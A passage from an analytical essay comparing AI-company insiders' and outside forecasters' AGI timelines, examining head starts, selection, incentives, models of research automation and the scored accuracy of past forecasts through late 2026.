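Insiders use models before the public does. If this head start explained the disagreement, the two groups' timelines should differ by about the length of the head start, and outside forecasts should jump toward the insiders' whenever a company releases a model.

Lab insiders' head start is probably months rather than years. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers. Training runs can take another three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Staff can watch the results as they come in. A reasonable guess is that finished internal models are three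 to nine months ahead of public ones, and that early training results and unpublished research give staff up to about a year's notice.

If METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, a model six months ahead of public ones can do tasks about 2.7 times as long. Such a model would be impressive to use, but an outsider who follows the trend already expects the public to have one like it in six months. Early access gives insiders important new information only if the model is well above the trend. Six months is also only an eighth of the gap between Amodei's forecast and Metaculus's, and less than 2% of the gap between his forecast and that of LEAP's experts.

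The best reply is that insiders also have evidence about whether progress is about to speed up. They know which experiments worked and how much AI is helping their own researchers. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data on this exists only inside the companies. METR's November report on Anthropic, which helped move Eli Lifland's forecast by about three years, gives a rough idea of how much such information can change a forecast. A LEAP panelist who doubts that automated research matters so much might change their forecast less, and even a three-year change would leave most of the 28-year gap.

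The head start could also grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. The most common reasons for withholding the models were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers takes computing power the company could use for research. Others thought companies would have to release their models because they need the revenue. If a company held its models back for two years and time horizons kept doubling at the recent rate, its best model would handle tasks about 50 times as long as its public model could. Outsiders judging by public models would then be badly out of date.

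Some insiders cite their experience more than any secret information. One of Field and colleagues' participants, who had left a frontier company, said that people inside remember the objections from two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". This is a fair point, but outsiders can check old objections too.

People's experience of using AI at work is a less reliable guide to AI progress. In METR's (2026) survey of AI usage, the median participant said AI tools made them three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected changes in speed to overstate changes in value, and it gives tentative reasons to think even the value figures are too high. People who judge AI progress by how fast their own work feels could therefore easily overestimate it.

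Private information also can't easily explain why insiders disagree with each other. Amodei and Hassabis both see unreleased models but disagree about whether AGI needs further breakthroughs. Although they see different companies' models, it would be surprising if only one company's results settled the question.

### Selection

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work at a company trying to build it. Participants in Field and colleagues' study said "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies.

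This could produce a large gap even if nobody had any private information. Suppose that 30% of researchers expect AGI soon, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a frontier company. The believers' share of company staff would then be

(0.3 × 5) ÷ (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 68%

Most lab staff expect AGI soon, but they may have believed this before they joined rather than been convinced by something they saw at work. Surveys could test this by asking the same researchers for their timelines before and after they join, but none of the main ones does.

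Selection affects outsiders too. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in an accelerating loop) risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant thought academics worry about losing funding if they discuss such things. A university could end up with unusually sceptical staff for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

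Selection makes the number of insiders who agree weaker evidence than it seems, but it doesn't make their belief wrong. People who correctly foresaw that large neural networks would work had good reason to become early employees of the companies building them.

The main evidence against large differences between professions comes from LEAP. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that the groups don't differ systematically, which casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI company employees are optimists.

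However, this finding is weak evidence about what frontier insiders expect. Even if all 20 industry respondents from the leading AI companies expected faster progress than all of the other 56, the industry median would still fall among those 56, about a third of the way down from the most optimistic. Murphy and colleagues also warn that comparing subgroups reduces statistical power, so the study could easily miss moderate differences. And the comparison used LEAP's first three surveys, from 2025, whereas the AGI question was asked in 2026. The finding therefore doesn't show that frontier staff expect AGI around 2050.

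The difference between LEAP and company *leaders* is much clearer. Amodei has predicted overall unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. The experts expected hiring to slow somewhat, but nothing close to what Amodei described. Leaders may have more extreme views than their own staff, which would fit with both selection (very few people found an AGI company without expecting AGI) and incentives.

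Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. But only seven of their 25 participants were current frontier lab employees, and nine were academics. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Their study is therefore better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common the views are.

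LEAP's results did not change meaningfully when Murphy and colleagues adjusted for one form of selection they could measure. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those the institute invited, so the adjustment gave them less weight.

According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey probably missed frontier researchers. Adding them would make the survey's HLMI date earlier, but probably not by enough to match the insiders'. Suppose current respondents give HLMI an average chance of 20% by 2030 and frontier staff would give it 90%. Frontier staff would have to make up about 43% of the sample to bring the average to 50% (0.43 × 90% + 0.57 × 20% ≈ 50%), and a survey with that many of them would be sampling a different population.

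### Incentives

Short timelines help AI companies raise money and recruit. An investor will pay more for a company that might automate most office work in three years than for one that might take thirty, and an ambitious engineer would rather join the first. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers see company leaders' claims as marketing. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that frontier companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to do it.

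If money were the whole explanation, insiders should stop talking about short timelines when doing so is bad for their employer or themselves. Several have done the opposite:

- Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that the rush to "self-improving superintelligence" was gambling with people's lives, as Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported.
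- By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by frontier company employees in favour of pacing AI development. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.
- OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among the authors of Chan and colleagues' paper, which urges governments to consider requiring companies to report on how far they have automated their research.

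Coxon's resignation is the strongest of these, because a researcher gives up far more by quitting than by signing a letter. Signing was probably quite safe at companies where hundreds of colleagues had also signed, and a person could want slower development without expecting AGI in any particular year. A sceptic might add that calling your product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and that established companies can cope with new rules more easily than small rivals.

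I think the evidence rules out that insiders privately expect AGI to be decades away and lie about it, but they could still have sincerely come to believe what their income and social circle reward. Academics have incentives too. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

### How much to update on a biased source

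An outsider doesn't have to choose between trusting insiders and ignoring them. Suppose an insider would claim short timelines with probability 0.9 if AGI really is coming soon, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't, because of selection and incentives. An outsider who starts at 20% and hears the claim should move to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

The ratio of the two probabilities, 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, determines how much the outsider should update. If the insider would make the claim equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the outsider shouldn't update. The table applies the same calculation to other things an insider might do. All the probabilities are invented.

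| What the insider does | Chance if AGI is coming soon | Chance if it isn't | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims short timelines | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Doesn't claim short timelines | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Resigns and warns that AGI is close | 0.02 | 0.005 | 50% |

An insider who declines to claim short timelines should shift an outsider's estimate much more than one who makes the expected claim, because biased sources are most informative when they go against their bias. The resignation is strong evidence here only because I assumed it is four times as likely if AGI is close as if it is not. If people who resign are mainly the most committed believers, the true ratio could be much nearer to 1.

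Hearing from more insiders helps only if they reached their views separately. Two independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 20% probability to 36%, and it would take seven to raise it above 80%. But people at the same company see the same results, talk to each other and often own shares in it. A thousand of them might provide only as much evidence as a few independent people.

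### Different models of progress

Even with the same information and no bias, people could forecast very different dates because they disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Many insiders expect a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Chan and colleagues argue for taking this possibility seriously and describe what could prevent it.

Their argument depends on a quantity r, the "returns to research effort". It compares how quickly better AI adds to the research workforce with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a simple version of the model, where AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

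| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months |

Progress gradually fades if r is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. People who disagree modestly about r can therefore disagree by decades about dates, and the data behind the estimates are limited.

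Other bottlenecks may well appear. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether this would stop the loop mixed. Large training runs take months however clever the researchers are. Some tasks may also stay hard to automate. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process speeds up by

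1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.8 times

Making the AI faster can never raise the overall speedup above five times. Automating 95% of the work would raise it to about 17 times, so a lot depends on whether the human share keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues think hard tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough, but they have no direct data on which tasks will be hard. They also say productivity gains so far are too small to trigger one.

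Insiders and outsiders can even agree on which part of research is harder for AI. Fifteen of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Affiliation doesn't determine everyone's view. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, since so much of it is searching through possible settings and designs.

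LEAP's experts often wrote about bottlenecks in the wider economy. One compared them to the Suez and Panama canals, which would become much more costly bottlenecks if global shipping increased dramatically. Another thought that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, because "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". These are good reasons to expect AI to affect employment slowly, but weaker reasons to expect AGI to arrive late, since LEAP's definition requires a system that companies can buy but doesn't require wide adoption. Some panelists may still have let their expectations about adoption affect their AGI forecasts.

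Some direct evidence suggests that the choice of model affects forecasts more than news does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that changes to the AI Futures Project's model since *AI 2027* shifted the project's median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. Most of this shift came from modelling the automation of AI research differently, and the modelling changes affected the project's views more than new evidence did. People who expect the same benchmark results can also disagree about dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts differ mainly because they interpret benchmarks differently.

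### When both sides assume the same evidence

If insiders' private information were the main cause of the disagreement, outsiders should come to agree with them once both have the same evidence. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested a hypothetical version of this in a 2025 pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

METR and the institute first asked participants for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period in which effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as extra hardware, grows at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They then asked participants to suppose that AI had achieved various results in research by 2027, and to answer again.

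| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

When both groups assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects, the gap between them fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. They seem to have doubted that AI would get that good so soon more than they doubted what would follow if it did. The experts' median barely changed, perhaps because many already expected such systems or because they thought other obstacles would remain.

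Other evidence didn't bring the groups' views closer in the same way. Both thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. When participants supposed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

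The widest disagreement was about extreme societal events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probabilities for these events were at least 36 times the superforecasters', and the gap remained when both groups assumed AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

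The pilot therefore suggests that shared evidence could resolve much of the disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much less about how it will affect the world. This evidence is weak, though, because METR selected the experts for their experience in AI research or forecasting, so they weren't a sample of frontier insiders, and some participants interpreted the questions differently. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react to evidence they haven't seen.

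The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how forecasters reacted to evidence in a different area, biological risk. After they saw the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help people with laboratory biology, their forecasts converged into a notably narrower range. But they also saw each other's forecasts, so some may have moved because of the trial and others because they didn't want to be outliers.

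## Which group's forecasts have been more accurate

Nobody seems to have scored frontier-company staff and outside forecasters on the same set of AI questions. In separate results so far, outside forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while company leaders have mostly expected developments sooner than they happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest scored test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the specialists typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. The results therefore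 can't show how well staff at frontier AI labs would have done.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions with people of their own kind, and after that the institute merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the process rewarded accurate forecasts and also written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (The two groups mostly failed to persuade each other about the long-run risks.)

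By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
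| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The specialists gave the higher probability every time. Suppose someone began by trusting the two groups equally on AI. Each result should shift her toward the specialists by the ratio in the last column, and if the results were independent she could multiply the ratios:

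2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Under the specialists' forecasts, the chance of all four results together was about 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'.

Odds of 65 to 1 are much too strong, though, because the four results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which pushed up all four. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that models would soon do well on MATH would surely have raised her forecast for MMLU too.

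A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose both groups thought the world could be "fast", in which case each result had a 90% chance, or "slow", in which case each had a 2% chance. The specialists gave the fast world 25% and the superforecasters gave it 9%. Each result then gets 24% from the specialists and 9.9% from the superforecasters, which is close to the real averages of 24.6% and 9.7%. Multiplying four ratios would favour the specialists by about 34 to 1. But the chance of all four results happening together is really

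- specialists: 0.25 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 16.4%
- superforecasters: 0.09 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 5.9%

so the correct ratio is only 2.8 to 1. After the first result, the specialists would have been 94% sure they were in the fast world and the superforecasters 82% sure, so the other three results could hardly separate them. The real questions were probably less tightly linked than this, and the fair figure lies somewhere between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. The lower end seems more plausible, given that two of the four results are about mathematics and all of them come from much the same kind of model.

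A smaller problem is that the benchmark percentages appear to be the chance each group gave to models scoring at least as high as they did. A proper comparison would use the chance each group gave to scores close to the actual one.

The specialists also did badly, though less badly than the superforecasters. On the Olympiad question, an uninformed guess of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The specialists' forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95.

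Outside AI, the specialists' advantage disappeared or reversed. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which brought them closer to the outcome only in AI. Four AI results are too few to rule out that specialists tend to expect more from technology in general, and that AI may just have been the field where progress was fast.

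Across all topics, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat. The result suggests that anyone who departs from a trend, in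 either direction, should have a good reason, but given this mix of questions, it doesn't establish that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

### Forecasts for 2025 from people who follow AI

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which put the group much closer to company leaders than to LEAP's experts.

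| Benchmark | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

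Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath came from good timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after. Epoch AI's analyst, who follows these tests professionally, says he had expected the score to pass 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast.

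Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents assumed that revenue would triple at most, or close to it, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated number therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

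By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for RE-Bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been about the benchmarks, but far too sure about revenue.

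The most useful comparison for timelines is within this crowd. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, meaning that two equally skilled groups would differ by at least this much 39% of the time. People with short timelines tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, for example on FrontierMath, but they weren't noticeably more accurate.

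### LEAP's near-term forecasts

LEAP's experts have had fewer questions resolve, and they have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

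A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the test then had only 15 hard problems. Earlier models had together solved three, with no single model solving more than one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, one lucky solution raises a score by almost seven percentage points. The problem sets also change every quarter, so later scores could be lower, but the institute has said the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

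In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, so the score for that date may turn out much higher than the panel expected.

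FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between LEAP's panel and AI Digest's respondents. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and says he was more bullish than most LEAP panelists. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and they were right. By September 2026 the score had reached 94%. On this benchmark, people who choose to follow AI closely seem to have forecast better than LEAP's more eminent panel. Their short timelines may not be the reason, since AI Digest respondents with longer timelines did just as well.

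LEAP's median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were close together, at 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR's May figure for Mythos, 3 hours 6 minutes, exceeded only the public's median. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this figure already accounted for nearly all the growth the experts expected for the year, with more than seven months left. METR published it three days before the survey closed, so late respondents could have seen it, and those who did presumably had little reason to forecast a horizon near 3 hours.

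Estimates of the current time horizon are indirect. Naam discusses a method that infers time horizons from a general index of AI capability, and his ratios imply an 80% horizon of about six hours for Google's models and nearly nine for OpenAI's. If these figures are right, LEAP's medians were too low by about half or more, and Todd's forecast of six hours was good. But an extrapolation from an index is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Naam thinks such estimates are badly misleading about real work.

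Revenue has also grown faster than LEAP's panel expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. Panelists were closer on adoption. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

The biggest miss was by published researchers, on mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, according to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced what looks like a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. Formal recognition could take years, but if either result stands, the researchers' median was 28 years late. LEAP's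 experts look much better here, since they gave a 60% chance by 2040 and also counted AI that only helps substantially with a solution. Todd, who had published a case for AGI by 2030, gave only 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to expect this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that this is what happened. So forecasters have not underestimated the pace of change in every area.

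### Insiders' dated claims

Unlike LEAP's questions, few insiders' claims have exact wording, a deadline and a judge. The status column below is current as of December 2026.

| Claim | Due | Status | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed | Ryan Greenblatt; AI Forecast Ledger |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
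| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, by a debatable test | AI Forecast Ledger |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | Nobody yet |

In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He concluded that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, although he called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His prediction missed by a wide margin for the world's code but came closer for Anthropic's, since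 Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing most of the code the company committed. The deadline has passed in either case, so later progress can only show how far off the timing was. Nobody can score the twelve-month claim because Amodei said "may" instead of giving a probability.

Greenblatt also thinks the measure is bad. When AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, the company's staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster. If the forecast had come true, it would therefore have been weaker evidence of AI progress than people on both sides assumed.

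The verdicts on Musk and Altman come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that uses language models to check its grading. It counts one of five settled forecasts as correct, but this isn't a success rate for insiders. The site says it picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier company, made the only correct forecast, about the Olympiad gold medal.

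The ledger also doesn't always grade what was predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but not whether his prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021 was wrong. Altman's claim is similarly hard to grade because it is unclear what an AI agent must do to count as having joined the workforce. Musk's is the clearest miss of the three.

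#### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast matters most for AGI timelines, and it is due about now. In March 2025 the company made a submission to the US government about AI systems with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its blog post on the submission said "we expect" these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. But the submission said they "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, and the Amodei essay cited in the blog post said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt treated the forecast as a probability of about 50%, compared with his own 6%.

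He interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. He would call Anthropic's forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is almost seven months away, but no publicly known system appears to qualify today.

Powerful AI arriving in time would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than a miss would be for Greenblatt's. Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that it wouldn't arrive in time, and Anthropic gave about 50%, so a miss would favour Greenblatt's forecast by 0.94 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.9 to 1. If it does arrive, the result would favour Anthropic's forecast by 0.5 ÷ 0.06, or about 8 to 1. Greenblatt accepts that a miss would be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgment, though he thinks the company should admit the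 miss and update.

Because he didn't want to wait until 2027, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic were right. He took the scenario in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length and got this path:

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | About 5 times, and AI completes 90% of tasks that take an engineer a few weeks |
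| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 on this path, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive.

Evidence from the past few months is mixed. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would need to be about ten times as fast to make overall progress 70% faster, which is roughly the speed-up Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic from METR's November report. By his conversion, Anthropic is well ahead of what he expected and roughly on the path he thought so unlikely. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, the conversion was a guess, and AI could be speeding up research in ways other than faster engineering.

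Naam presents evidence against this. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for impossible tasks and broken tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The path above required 90% success on tasks lasting weeks. Even allowing for differences between companies and for researchers giving AI vague instructions, these results fall far short of that. They also mean that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than a hundred.

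The same scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. He puts overall progress since the scenario came out at 70% to 90% of the pace it described, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project's review. Greenblatt's revenue forecast was also too low. He expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion around May 2027, ten months after OpenAI and Anthropic did.

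#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 is the only insider claim in the table that has been judged a success. OpenAI made that judgment itself in September, using its own measurements. It describes the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days.

The figure of 16 minutes at 80% success makes OpenAI's claim to have met its goal look generous, but doesn't directly contradict it. OpenAI's description doesn't mention a success rate, and human interns also fail quite often at tasks lasting several days. Well-defined tasks are easier than the mix of tasks researchers actually give AI. Still, OpenAI set the goal, chose how to measure it and announced that it had passed, which shows much less than a LEAP panelist's forecast on a question somebody else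 resolves. OpenAI did publish month-by-month data on how often AI succeeded, which let Naam and others dispute its claim.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Jakub Pachocki presented the company's internal dates in late 2025, he warned that they "may be quite wrong". People will probably argue about what counts as an automated AI researcher, as with Sholto Douglas's prediction about continual learning.

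### How far short-run accuracy carries over to AGI dates

The tournament tested whether the best short-run forecasters share a view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. Accuracy could still predict views on AGI dates, but this is less likely given AI Digest's data, in which people with shorter and longer timelines were about equally accurate.

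Forecasters who predict the same benchmark results but disagree about when AGI will arrive will get the same scores on benchmark questions, so those scores can't show whose AGI forecasts are more accurate.

LEAP's experts were wrong about benchmarks, so any expert whose late AGI date depended on slow benchmark progress should now move it earlier. Someone who thought AGI was far away because benchmarks leave out most of a job has much less reason to change their date, and Naam's internal data even gives some support for their view.

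The misses since 2025 are also less independent than they look, for much the same reason as in the tournament. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. If other forecasters reasoned as he did, the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath and the time horizon are largely the same mistake. Had the trend slowed, the same caution would have looked wise on all three. Todd also overlooked that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

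Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months would have happened in six to eighteen. That is a delay of at most a year, but it could make the wait up to three times as long as forecast. Nobody knows whether the delay on a longer forecast would stay at a year or grow in proportion.

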